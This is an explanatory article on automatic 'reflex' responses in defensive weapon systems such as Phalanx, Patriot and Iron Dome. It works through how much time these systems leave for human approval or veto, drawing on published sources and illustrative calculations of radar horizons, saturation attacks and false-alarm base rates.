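# Automatic responses to perceived threats in weapon systems, and the time they leave for human judgement

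## What a reflex response is, and which machines have one

Several kinds of weapon can fire without a person approving the shot. Most are defensive, such as radar-guided guns that protect warships from missiles, batteries that shoot down rockets on their way to a town, and launchers on tanks that break up anti-tank grenades before they hit. Armed forces automated these weapons because such attacks often leave the defender only seconds, and a person who had to study the radar picture, decide and press a button would often be too late. Engineers built the first system of this kind during the Second World War, and dozens of countries now own one. Because the weapon fires so quickly, people have to judge when it should fire before the attack begins, and the machine then applies that judgement to a case nobody has looked at.

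A *reflex response* is an action that a sensor reading, or a combination of readings, triggers directly under a rule somebody fixed in advance. The action might be firing a gun or launching an interceptor. No person or program first considers whether the case might be an exception. A land mine, the simplest example, explodes when weight presses on its plate, and nothing in its mechanism distinguishes a soldier from a child.

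### Reflexes, drills and deliberation

The term "reflex" comes from physiology. When something suddenly stretches a muscle, the muscle contracts against the pull before the person can choose to respond. *Temporal shift in task factor influence across the stretch reflex* (Torell, Rohlén and Dimitriou, 2026) reports that the first contraction starts 20 to 25 milliseconds after the stretch, and that a later one, whose signals pass partly through the brain, starts at 50 milliseconds. Muscle activity in the upper arm counts as voluntary only from about 100 milliseconds after the stretch.

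Their experiments also show that a person's purpose can shape a reflex. Participants held the handle of a robot and saw a target light up. A quarter or three quarters of a second later, the robot pushed their hand 3.5 centimetres towards the target or away from it. The earliest muscle activity depended mainly on the load already on the arm and the direction of the push. By 75 to 99 milliseconds after the push, it also depended strongly on where the target lay. In these trials, though, the purpose was already in place when the push came.

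Soldiers acquire similar responses by repetition. The U.S. Army's *Battle Drills* (2014) defines a drill as "a collective action rapidly executed without applying a deliberate decision-making process". In the drill for coming under fire, soldiers take the nearest cover and shoot back as soon as they reach it. This keeps them alive long enough for the platoon leader to work out how large the enemy force is and which of its flanks is open, and then choose what to do next. The immediate response still leaves some discretion, because squad and team leaders have to locate "known or suspected" enemy positions before they engage them.

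The platoon leader ends with *deliberation*, the slow and effortful weighing of reasons for and against an act before doing it. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey draws on Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* to apply the psychology of deliberation to weapons. Fast automatic processes handle routine tasks such as riding a bicycle or playing tennis. Deliberative reasoning, which handles tasks such as making a diplomatic decision, needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. The automatic process starts first, and a person can override it when the circumstances are new. Sharkey is concerned that hurried supervisors fall back on fast reasoning, which tends to jump to conclusions.

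A machine's rule resembles fast human reasoning in little besides speed. People reasoning quickly make up stories to fill gaps in what they know. In Sharkey's example, an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may think they are loading rifles. The computer that controls a ship's gun only compares numbers with limits. People can also switch to slower reasoning, as when a cyclist meets ice and starts to think about balance. The gun has no slower process that could override its rule in unusual circumstances, so only a person could do that.

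### If this reading, then this act

*Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook (Russell and Norvig, 1995), calls the simplest program of this type a *simple reflex agent*. The program turns raw sensor data into a short description of the situation, looks for a rule whose condition matches the description, and carries out that rule's action. The book's example is an automated taxi with the rule "if the car in front is braking, then brake".

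Russell and Norvig contrast the reflex agent with a goal-based agent, a program that has a goal, such as avoiding other cars, and some knowledge of how cars move, and works out from these that it should brake. If it starts to rain, the goal-based agent can update its estimate of how well the brakes work, which changes all the behaviour that depends on that estimate. To get the same change in a reflex agent, somebody has to rewrite its rules. Russell and Norvig explain that the reflex agent never considers what will happen if it acts, because the designer "has precomputed the correct action for various cases". The deliberation therefore happened earlier, when the designer decided how the agent should respond to each type of case.

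The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on the warships of the United States and many other countries, works by a rule of this kind. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists what its control system checks: whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the defended point if it keeps to its predicted path, and how fast it is moving. Written out as a condition and an action, that gives:

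```
if    the range to the object is decreasing
and   its predicted path meets the ship
and   its speed lies between the lower and the upper limit
then  fire
```

Operators can adjust the two speed limits by hand. The rule is a simplification, since aiming and choosing among several targets require separate code. The gun is also slightly more complex than the simplest agent, because its computer must store several successive readings to predict a target's path. Russell and Norvig call this kind of machine a reflex agent with internal state. Storing readings makes the trigger more elaborate, but the computer still doesn't weigh the circumstances of each case.

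The rule doesn't mention missiles or enemies. The designers wanted a gun that shoots at missiles attacking the ship, but they could only build one that shoots at radar returns with a certain course and speed. Most of the time the two are the same. When they differ, the gun responds to the radar return. A friendly aircraft flying straight at the ship within the speed limits would satisfy every line of the rule, and a real missile outside those limits would fail the third line. It therefore helps to speak of a *perceived threat*, meaning anything the system classes as a threat, whether or not it is one.

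The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in a later edition of the textbook gives a harmless example of the same problem. Some older cars have tail lights, brake lights and turn signals arranged so that a single video frame does not always show whether the car is braking. A simple reflex agent driving behind one would either brake continually for no reason or never brake.

Armed forces try to narrow the gap with safeguards, each of which only gives the system one more reading. According to SIPRI, they generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft during operations, so that the system fires only in zones where an attack is safe. Larger missile defences often carry equipment that sends a query to an approaching aircraft and recognises the reply of a friendly one, but close-in guns rarely do. The equipment can confirm only friendly aircraft, so one that does not reply may be an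 enemy, an airliner or an ally with a broken transmitter.

### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Writers describe the same gun as automatic, automated or autonomous, and they define these words differently. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) describe a common usage that distinguishes machines by their complexity. "Automatic" covers simple mechanical responses, as in a toaster, a trip wire or a mine. "Automated" covers more complex systems that follow rules, such as a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves, whose behaviour nobody can predict just by inspecting the code. Scharre and Horowitz add that there are no clear boundaries between these levels of complexity.

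Others use different criteria. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished automatic machines, which work in a structured and predictable environment, from autonomous ones, which work in an open and changing one. Computer scientists often go by where a machine's behaviour comes from. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines what it does, and not autonomous if it follows its designer's prior decisions.

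The Phalanx is not autonomous by the lecture notes' test, but it is an *autonomous weapon system* by the US Department of Defense's definition, which requires only that the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, also counts the Phalanx as an early type of autonomous weapon, because it applies force in response to sensor inputs. This broad sense, which does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, is the usual one in debates about weapons, though states are still negotiating an official wording.

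Scharre and Horowitz recommend distinguishing between how complex a machine is, what control a person has over it, and which task it performs. They compare a mine with a toaster to show why the task matters. Both use a very simple mechanical switch and run without human involvement once set, but their risks are very different.

A trigger's complexity does affect how well people can understand it. The American policy group ARI wrote in April 2026 that older systems, such as the Patriot air defence missile and the US Navy's Aegis combat system, run on deterministic if-then code, so the same input produces the same output and engineers can trace why. Machine-learning systems get their decision rules from training data, and in conditions outside that data they fail in ways their designers cannot reliably predict. Swope, in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines*, welcomes the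 newer kind. He compares a magnetic sea mine to a closing Venus flytrap because it reacts to a single input. He presents the Bullfrog, an AI-enabled gun against drones, as a leap beyond that because it builds a fuller picture from its sensors before identifying a drone as hostile. This may well reduce mistakes, but if the classification "hostile drone" leads straight to firing, the Bullfrog in its fully autonomous mode still has a reflex response, even though engineers did not write its trigger line by line.

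### In, on and out of the loop

Human control is usually described by a person's role in a loop that runs from detection to firing. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each use of force. With a *human on the loop*, the system fires by itself, but a person monitors it and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, a person does neither.

SIPRI found that air defence systems generally offer both an approval mode and a supervised mode, so the same battery may have a reflex response in one mode and not in the other. In the approval mode, the machine detects, tracks and ranks targets, but a person must approve the launch. In the supervised mode, the machine launches unless someone aborts. For Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on how imminent the threat is and on the circumstances of the operation. The US Navy reserves the fully automatic mode of Aegis for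 self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. SIPRI presumes that close-in guns such as the Phalanx run in the supervised mode as standard, since they are the last line of defence, but it notes that public information is scarce.

The boundary between "on" and "out of" the loop is disputed. Scharre and Horowitz class the Phalanx as human-supervised, but *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on lethal autonomous weapons, puts both the Phalanx and Iron Dome out of the loop. The entry gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in an area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry does not class it as supervised, because once on, it selects and engages targets on its own, and a human can monitor and react far less well than the machine. Heyns made a related point in 2013, arguing that when a machine decides too fast for anyone to override it, people are in practice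 out of the loop, even if the manual provides for an override.

Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that controllers may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement, but write that they can still shut the system down afterwards. This can prevent a second mistake, but it doesn't help anyone hit by the first. A person "on the loop" therefore has the formal power to intervene, but how useful that power is depends on how many seconds they have to use it.

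### The machines

Land mines are the oldest and simplest case. Matthew Bolton, a political scientist interviewed in *5 weapons that don't need a human to pull the trigger* (Hall, 2015), calls them "analogue" autonomous weapons and reads the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines as a sign that many states object to killing triggered by the victim. Scharre and Horowitz note that discussions of autonomous weapons generally leave mines out because they are predictable and stay where they are placed.

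Automatic air defence began with the Mark 56, which Bell Laboratories and the Radiation Laboratory at MIT developed during the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved a great deal since, but SIPRI finds the operating principle unchanged. The Phalanx followed in 1980, and by 2015 some 25 navies used it. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes how the Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. A land version, the Centurion C-RAM, protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The ship's gun can also engage fast attack boats, but the land version is limited to projectiles in the air. SIPRI attributes this difference mainly to the greater danger on land of hitting the wrong target or causing collateral damage.

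Patriot and Iron Dome fire missiles to defend a wide area, such as a city or an army on the move. Iron Dome's rule has the extra condition that an interceptor launches only if the system predicts that the incoming rocket will land somewhere worth defending. People made that judgement of worth when they set the parameters, and during an attack the computer only compares the predicted landing point with them.

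Active protection systems do the same job for a single armoured vehicle. A sensor picks up an approaching rocket or missile, and the system fires small rockets or a shotgun-like blast at it, or jams its guidance. SIPRI's dataset had 17 of them, the oldest from 1978. Israel used one, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in the 2006 Lebanon war.

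Apart from mines and the SGR-A1, all these defences fire at objects. The SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun for the border with North Korea, targets people. Hall reports that it has an automatic mode. Scharre and Horowitz found that published sources contradict each other on whether it can fire without a person's authorisation.

The number of countries with such machines depends on which systems one counts. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz found at least 30 countries that used or were developing a defence with a human-supervised automatic mode. Two years later SIPRI found air defence systems that it classed as automatic or semi-automatic in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI counted a wider category, which included equipment as old as the Soviet S-75 missile of 1957, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth. Both counts are now old, but they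 show that automatic defence was ordinary military equipment well before the present argument about military AI.

### Airbags, brakes and reactors

Reflex responses are common outside weapon systems, and people mostly welcome them. An airbag inflates when a sensor registers a violent deceleration, without waiting for the driver's consent. Emergency braking systems stop a car when an obstacle comes too close. A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts down the chain reaction when certain readings pass set limits. Some military aircraft have a system that takes the controls from a disoriented pilot who is about to fly into the ground. All of these machines act on a fixed rule without deliberation, so the lack of deliberation alone cannot explain why reflex responses in weapons trouble people.

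One difference between a reactor's automatic shutdown system and a ship's automatic gun is the harm a mistake can do. After a needless shutdown, the operator loses some money but can restart the reactor, while a missed shutdown could be a catastrophe. Engineers can therefore set the limits cautiously and accept many *false alarms*, cases in which the system classes something harmless as a threat. They have no similarly safe setting for a ship's gun, because the crew may die if it doesn't fire at a real missile, and if it fires at a harmless aircraft, no one can reverse the shot and the people on board may die.

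The other difference is in who bears the harm. Airbags and automatic brakes exist to protect people, and the harm they can cause, such as an airbag injury or a collision from behind, is a side effect. A weapon destroys what it is aimed at, and the people there have usually not agreed to the risk. Defenders of the Phalanx and similar systems reply that the target is an incoming rocket, which, as the legal scholar David Akerson told Hall, "has already established hostility". But a radar return can resemble a rocket's without coming from one, and in the Iraq war Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

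## Where the seconds go: the time budget of an automatic defence

A person supervising an automatic gun has only the time that the attack and the machine leave over. For a missile flying straight at a ship, that time is:

```
(detection range − last useful range) / speed − machine time
```

The detection range is the distance at which the ship's sensors first pick up the missile. The last useful range is the shortest distance at which a hit on the missile still protects the ship, since debris from a missile destroyed very close in can still strike the hull. Dividing the difference between these two ranges by the missile's speed gives the *time budget*, the time between detecting a threat and the last moment at which a response can still work. The machine uses part of this time to track the missile, aim and get a shot to it, and a person can use the rest.

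### A missile just above the waves

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the sea, where the curve of the Earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are fairly close. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* (2026) gives the usual formula for the distance at which such a missile comes into view, with all lengths in kilometres:

```
distance = √(2kR × radar height) + √(2kR × missile height)
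```

R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and k is 4/3, a correction for the way air normally bends radar waves downwards. A radar 20 metres above the sea contributes 18.4 km and a missile at 5 metres contributes 9.2 km, so the missile comes over the radar's horizon at about 27.6 km.

The other numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the last useful range is 5 km and the machine needs 10 seconds. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile takes 75 seconds to cover the 22.6 km in between, which leaves a person about 65 seconds. At 850 metres per second it takes 27 seconds, which leaves about 17. The second missile is less than three times as fast but leaves only about a quarter of the time, because the machine still needs 10 seconds.

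The two speeds are realistic. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, puts Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2 at around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second. QinetiQ, which sells practice targets, says on its page *Aerial targets* that sea-skimming missiles flying at two to four times the speed of sound typically give a crew less than a minute. The horizon formula gives similar times, about 40 seconds to impact at the lower speed and 20 at the higher.

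The 5 km limit is cautious for a ship with a close-in gun. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile that had come within a nautical mile, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). At the speed Tollast gives, that missile was about six seconds from impact. Reducing the last useful range to one mile (1.6 km) would give a person 11 more seconds against the slow missile and 4 more against the fast one, but the ship would have nothing left to try if the gun missed.

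The 65 seconds is a best case, because the radar may not pick out a small missile against waves and coastline as soon as it clears the horizon. A crew that spends all of that time deciding also gives up any chance of a second shot. The *veto window* is the part of the time budget in which a person can still stop the response. It closes much earlier than the time calculated from the formula if the machine fires as soon as it is ready, as a defence in supervised mode may do.

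For the fastest missiles, the formula can give a negative number. *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*, a 2021 US Navy call for research proposals listed on HigherGov, warns that low-flying missiles may allow as little as 10 seconds between crossing the radar horizon and impact. A machine that needed 10 seconds would then be too slow even with no time set aside for human judgement.

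Ballistic missiles climb high and come into view sooner, so destroyers have several minutes against a hypersonic re-entry vehicle, according to the same Navy document. After months of Houthi attacks, the captain of USS Carney, Commander Jeremy Robertson, gave a much shorter estimate of "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish (Nieberg, 2024, *USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles*). In that time the crew had to establish that the missile was inbound and within reach, and that none of their own sailors were out on deck. The figures may differ partly because Robertson was describing the crew's work, while the Navy figure is for how long the missile is in view.

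### How long a person needs

To use the time, a person has to notice the threat, understand the situation, decide and act. The most thorough measurements of how long this takes come from research on partly automated cars, in which a driver has to take back control when the automation reaches its limits. Researchers in that field also use the term "time budget", for the time between the warning and the point where the automation reaches those limits.

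The physical part of a takeover is quick. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, cite a simulator study in which drivers took an average of half a second to look up from another task, 1.5 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and about 3 seconds to scan the mirrors. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on takeovers. One analysis of 520 cases from the literature found an average of 2.72 seconds from the warning to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking, though averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Most drivers' times are near the short end of the range but a minority take far longer, so a designer who plans for the average gives many drivers too little time.

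People take longer to understand a situation than to reach for the controls. Lu and colleagues showed 34 people animated scenes of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the four or six surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimate each car's speed relative to their own. Their placement of the cars improved with viewing time up to about 7 to 12 seconds, then levelled off. Their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

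People can still make a judgement after a shorter look, but less reliably. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists saw X-ray images for a quarter of a second. They caught 70 per cent of obvious cancers and 30 per cent of subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 per cent when they had unlimited time. In a driving simulator, people needed at least 8 seconds' warning to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as drivers who had been in control throughout. Few of those given 2 seconds' warning of a different hazard came through it safely.

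The danger can continue after the person acts. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 16,446 cases on real roads in which drivers took over from a driver-assistance system. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the car came within fewer seconds of a collision in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, on average.

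Recommended time budgets for drivers are therefore much longer than the reaction time. Those that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, they allow 6 seconds for the manoeuvre in addition to the 2.65 seconds the driver takes to respond.

These figures are only a rough guide to air defence. An operator at a console is already watching, has trained for this attack and can read a target's speed off the screen, so some of the driver's delays don't apply. But the operator also has work that the driver doesn't. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* (Grigoraș and Mușat, 2025) describes how a counter-drone crew identifies an unknown aircraft by querying its transponder, contacting the agencies that control the airspace, or comparing its position and timing with flight plans. A conversation with another headquarters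 can easily take longer than a 17-second budget allows. Robertson's 9 to 20 seconds, from a practised crew in combat, is close to the time Lu's participants needed to understand a motorway scene. His crew also had a comparatively easy identification to make, since a ballistic missile's path looks little like an airliner's.

### Time to approve, time to veto, no time

Attacks fall into three regimes, depending on how the time they leave compares with the time a person needs to make a judgement. The boundaries are approximate and shift with the crew's training and how hard the identification is.

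With more than about 20 seconds, a person has *time to approve*. They can look at the radar picture, ask a question or two and give or refuse permission to fire. The slow missile leaves 65 seconds, so it falls in this category.

Between roughly 3 and 20 seconds there is *time only to veto*. The fast missile, at 17 seconds, is near the top of this range. A trained operator could often approve the shot in that time, but some responses take far longer than average, so this may not be reliable enough. If the operator is late, a system that needs approval lets the missile hit the ship, while a system that fires unless someone objects fires without a complete human check. Commanders who fear the missile more than a mistaken shot will choose the second arrangement, even though the operator has the same time in both. Whether people can use a veto well under such pressure is a separate question.

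Below about 3 seconds, there is in practice no time for a considered intervention. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 300 metres per second arrives in a third of a second, and the vehicle's protection system has to detect it, track it and fire within that time. The driver in the simulator study would not yet have looked up. Cars can also leave people too little time to intervene. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports on two production-type cars that drifted out of their lanes in tests and issued a takeover request only 0.47 to 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver who relied on that warning would have had no real chance to intervene, despite having a formal duty to do so.

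Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call approval "management by consent" and the veto "management by exception". Because consent keeps the operator mentally engaged, they recommend it wherever possible, except when the available time is close to zero.

People also have to decide within seconds when they fire weapons themselves. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a fighter pilot may have a few seconds to decide whether to release a missile, and soldiers entering a room may have only fractions of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A decision made in under 20 seconds is therefore not necessarily worthless. But the soldiers at least see the person before firing, while the vehicle's crew learn of the grenade only after the system has destroyed it.

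### Several missiles at once

The times so far assume a single missile. In a *saturation attack*, the attacker sends so many weapons together that the defender cannot deal with them one by one. If eight of the fast missiles arrive at the same moment and one operator has to consider each in turn, the operator has about 2 seconds per missile instead of 17. Eight slow missiles would leave about 8 seconds each. Attackers can thus push a defence from one regime into the next without building a faster missile.

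Manufacturers have long offered nearly simultaneous arrival as a feature of their missiles. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993), an engineering study from Johns Hopkins University, cites French and Swedish firms describing how their missiles could do this by varying thrust or flying through preset waypoints. Such attacks are also harder for the automatic system to handle, because a ship can guide only a limited number of interceptors at a time.

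The spacing of arrivals matters more than the daily total, which can be misleading. Carney faced 19 threats on one October day. On 26 December 2023, another destroyer, USS Laboon, and aircraft from a carrier shot down 17 drones and missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 35 minutes. If all 17 had arrived in the same minute, the crews would have had far less time for each one.

Dividing the time by the number of missiles is also a simplification. An operator who sees eight tracks on the same bearing at the same speed may sensibly authorise fire on all of them at once. This saves time, but the operator would not separately assess an aircraft flying among the missiles.

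### The pressure from drones

Drones have made this problem more common. They usually fly much more slowly than missiles, so the shortage of time comes from their number and from how late a defence detects them. If a sensor detects a drone 3 km away, flying at 50 metres per second, and the defence can usefully engage it no closer than 500 metres, the drone takes 50 seconds to reach that limit. After the same 10 seconds of machine time, a person has 40 seconds to decide, or 4 seconds per drone if ten arrive together. Shephard's *Timelines are measured in seconds* (2026), an interview sponsored by the defence manufacturer L3Harris, also describes the time after detection as often a matter of seconds.

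Grigoraș and Mușat explain that current counter-drone command systems, including the US Army's, require operators to analyse each radar track themselves and then activate a weapon against each hostile one. Meanwhile, the operators must also track their own side's aircraft and choose among weapons as more drones arrive. Attackers leave them even less time by flying behind terrain that delays detection. Grigoraș and Mușat argue that manual effort grows with every drone while the time available does not, but they do not time any of these steps.

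One proposal is to keep people in charge of identifying targets and automate what follows. Once a person had confirmed a drone as hostile, the system would choose a weapon and keep engaging until the drone was down. People would then use the few seconds available for identification, where they are most needed. But a person would still have to confirm every track, and a large enough swarm would use up that time too.

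In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said that future defences should automatically identify a threat and select the weapon to use against it. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* quotes him: "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." He expected drone swarms to soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. The article also reports that Anduril won a $200 million contract in March 2025 to give the Marine Corps' vehicle-mounted air defence system more autonomy.

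Tests in 2026 continued in the same direction. In July a Pentagon counter-drone task force and Army Rangers assessed the Bumblebee V2, a quadcopter with target-recognition software for destroying small drones autonomously, according to Defense Daily's *Interview with Lt. Col. Adam Scher* (2026). *Armaments Center’s new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones* (Barth, 2026) reports that software from an Army project aimed a remotely operated gun accurately enough to destroy drones from a moving vehicle. These two kinds of autonomy have nearly opposite effects on human judgement. Automatic aiming shortens the machine time in the formula, so it can leave an operator longer to decide, whereas automatic target selection removes the operator's decision on each target.

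### How much of the shortage is chosen

Commanders and manufacturers tend to present the lack of time as a fact about modern weapons, to which automatic fire is the only answer. The missile's speed is indeed the attacker's choice. The defender has some influence over everything else in the formula, and changing the other numbers in the ship example shows how much each matters:

| Change to the example | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
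|---|---|---|
| None | 65 s | 17 s |
| Radar at 30 m instead of 20 m | 79 s | 22 s |
| Last useful range of 1.6 km instead of 5 km | 77 s | 21 s |
| Machine time of 5 s instead of 10 s | 70 s | 22 s |
| Radar on a balloon at 3,000 m | over 12 minutes | over 4 minutes |
| Missile launched from a shore 15 km away | 23 s | 2 s |

The largest gain comes from raising the sensor. *Extending the Horizon*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates how far away a radar can see a target flying at 300 feet. A radar 10 feet off the ground can see it from about 25 nautical miles, one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet from 144, and one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet from 323. These are geometric limits, and the radar also needs enough power to detect a target at that distance. The published gain for low-flying hypersonic missiles is smaller but still important. The abstract of a Navy-funded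 research award, reposted by Inknowvation, estimates that an airborne radar could increase the warning time from 10 seconds to between 50 and 60.

Airborne sensors have drawbacks. Aircraft are expensive to keep in the air, and commanders compete to use them for other missions. Weight limits can make an airborne radar less precise than one on the ground. In 2015 a prototype radar balloon from the US Army's JLENS programme broke loose in bad weather, drifted for hundreds of miles and crashed in Pennsylvania. CSIS says the accident discouraged further investment. A radar with ten times the range will also pick up many more harmless aircraft that somebody has to sort through.

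Passive receivers are a cheaper way to extend the warning time. When a missile searches for its target by radar, the ship can often detect that signal before its own radar detects the missile. Naval Forces' *Sharing is Caring* explains that the missile's pulse only has to travel one way to the ship, while the ship's radar has to detect a much weaker echo. The method fails against a missile that keeps its radar off, and Ousborne was already listing tighter control of emissions as a trend in 1993.

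Layered defence gives the crew a chance to stop a missile earlier. Before the Gravely incident, US destroyers had been intercepting Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a CNN report reprinted by Style Magazine. At Tollast's speed, a missile eight miles away is about 42 seconds from impact, and one a mile away is about 5 seconds from impact. By the time the missile reached the Phalanx, more than half a minute had passed in which an outer layer might have stopped it. Military Times reports that a senior defence official declined to comment on why the ship had used the Phalanx when it also carries longer-range weapons. Robertson said that Carney could not rely on an endless supply of defensive missiles, and that the crew worked out how to use the ship's five-inch gun on predictable targets, which saves missiles but means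 letting some threats come closer.

Staffing and software change how much time an operator has for each target. A second operator would double the time per missile from 2 seconds to 4, provided the two did not work on the same track. Gainey said that more sensors, more intelligence and more people mattered more than autonomous weapons. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage* (2026), an L3Harris representative named Shand attributes much of the operator's workload to poor system design, for example when several sensors raise ten separate alerts for a single drone. L3Harris sells systems meant to fix this, but the arithmetic supports Shand's point. An operator who has 17 seconds and needs 2 to dismiss each of nine duplicate alerts would run out of time before dealing with the drone.

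A force's position can matter as much as its equipment. Ousborne describes how operating close to a hostile coast gives a ship less warning and less distance in which to respond, and fills its radar picture with land echoes, airliners and merchant ships. In the example, a fast missile launched from a shore 15 km away leaves 2 seconds, however good the ship's radar. Ships sometimes have to operate there to escort merchant vessels or land troops, but the officers who send them have days or weeks to weigh the risks, including that of having to rely on automatic fire among civilian traffic.

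As defences improved, designers built missiles that flew lower or faster, reflected less radar energy and manoeuvred harder, a response Ousborne calls the "reactive threat". New missiles will probably take away part of any time that a navy gains from a better sensor. For crowded coastal waters, Ousborne proposed that operators tailor the weapon system to the threat with rules set beforehand, because he did not expect them to keep up by reacting in real time.

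## How a machine comes to treat something as a threat, and how it goes wrong

A weapon system can apply its preset rules only to what its computers report about the sky, and they build that report in stages. In several well-documented shoot-downs, the missile flew much as designed but hit a friendly jet or an airliner because the report was wrong or somebody misread it.

### From an echo to a launch

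An air defence system gets from a radar echo to a launch in five steps: detection, tracking, classification, threat ranking and the firing rule.

*Detection* begins with everything the radar receives, including waves, birds, rain and electrical noise as well as aircraft. The computer keeps the echoes stronger than some limit, discards the rest, and passes on a list of points, each with a position and a time.

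In *tracking*, a program joins radar points from successive sweeps that could belong to one moving object. The resulting track consists of a position, speed, course and predicted path. If two radars interfere with each other, the program can also build a track from points that no object produced.

In *classification*, the system compares the track with stored descriptions of missiles and aircraft and gives it a label, such as "ballistic missile" or "unknown aircraft". Patriot's computer classifies objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). One of these is whether the object answers a coded radio query known as IFF, for "identification friend or foe". The operator sees the labels as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The icon alone doesn't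 show how closely the track matched the stored description.

*Threat ranking* puts the labelled tracks in order of urgency, usually by how soon each could hit something and how much that thing matters. The ranking program cannot check the labels. If a harmless aircraft is labelled as a missile and is heading for the battery, it goes to the top of the list.

The *firing rule* determines whether the system launches, based on the top-ranked tracks, the operating mode and the state of the launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what a person can do at this point. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode and fires under an operator's supervision in automatic mode. In both modes, the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Both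 modes depend on the same labels, so an operator who authorises a shot may be approving a mistake made several steps earlier. To catch it, the operator needs information from outside that chain of steps, such as a flight plan or a call from another unit.

### False alarms and misses

Somebody has to choose how much evidence is enough at each step. One example is the lower speed limit in the Phalanx's rule. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second, and the Houthi cruise missiles in the Red Sea flew at about 300. A limit of 280 would exclude most airliners and include those missiles, but the gun would ignore a slower missile. Lowering the limit to 200 would include the slower missile but also the airliners. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error, false alarms or misses, only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better information, for example from a second sensor or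 a longer observation.

How far a crew should believe an alarm also depends on how many of the tracks around them are hostile to begin with. Statisticians call this proportion the *base rate*. Suppose a system raises an alarm for 99 per cent of hostile tracks and for 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 tracks, it would produce these results on a quiet patrol and during an attack:

| | Quiet patrol, 1 track in 1,000 hostile | Attack, 1 track in 50 hostile |
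|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks | 100 | 2,000 |
| Alarms for hostile tracks | 99 | 1,980 |
| Harmless tracks | 99,900 | 98,000 |
| Alarms for harmless tracks | 999 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 67% |

The equipment and the reading on the screen are the same in both columns, but on the quiet patrol ten alarms in eleven are false because there are so many harmless tracks to misidentify.

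Whether to fire on an alarm depends on what each mistake would cost. Call the cost of shooting at something harmless F, the cost of letting a real attack through M, and the probability that the track is hostile p. Firing costs (1 − p) × F on average, and holding fire costs p × M. Firing is the less costly choice when:

```
p × M > (1 − p) × F,   which is the same as   p > F / (F + M)
```

If a harmless track would be an airliner with 100 people on board and the ship has a crew of 300, the ship should fire only when the probability that the track is hostile is above 100/400, or 25 per cent. On the quiet patrol the probability is 9 per cent, so the ship should hold its fire: shooting would cause 91 deaths on average and waiting would cause 27. During the attack the same reading gives a probability of 67 per cent, so the ship should fire: shooting would cause 33 deaths on average and waiting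 would cause about 200. With this equipment and these numbers of people at risk, the ship should fire on this reading only if more than about 1 track in 300 is hostile.

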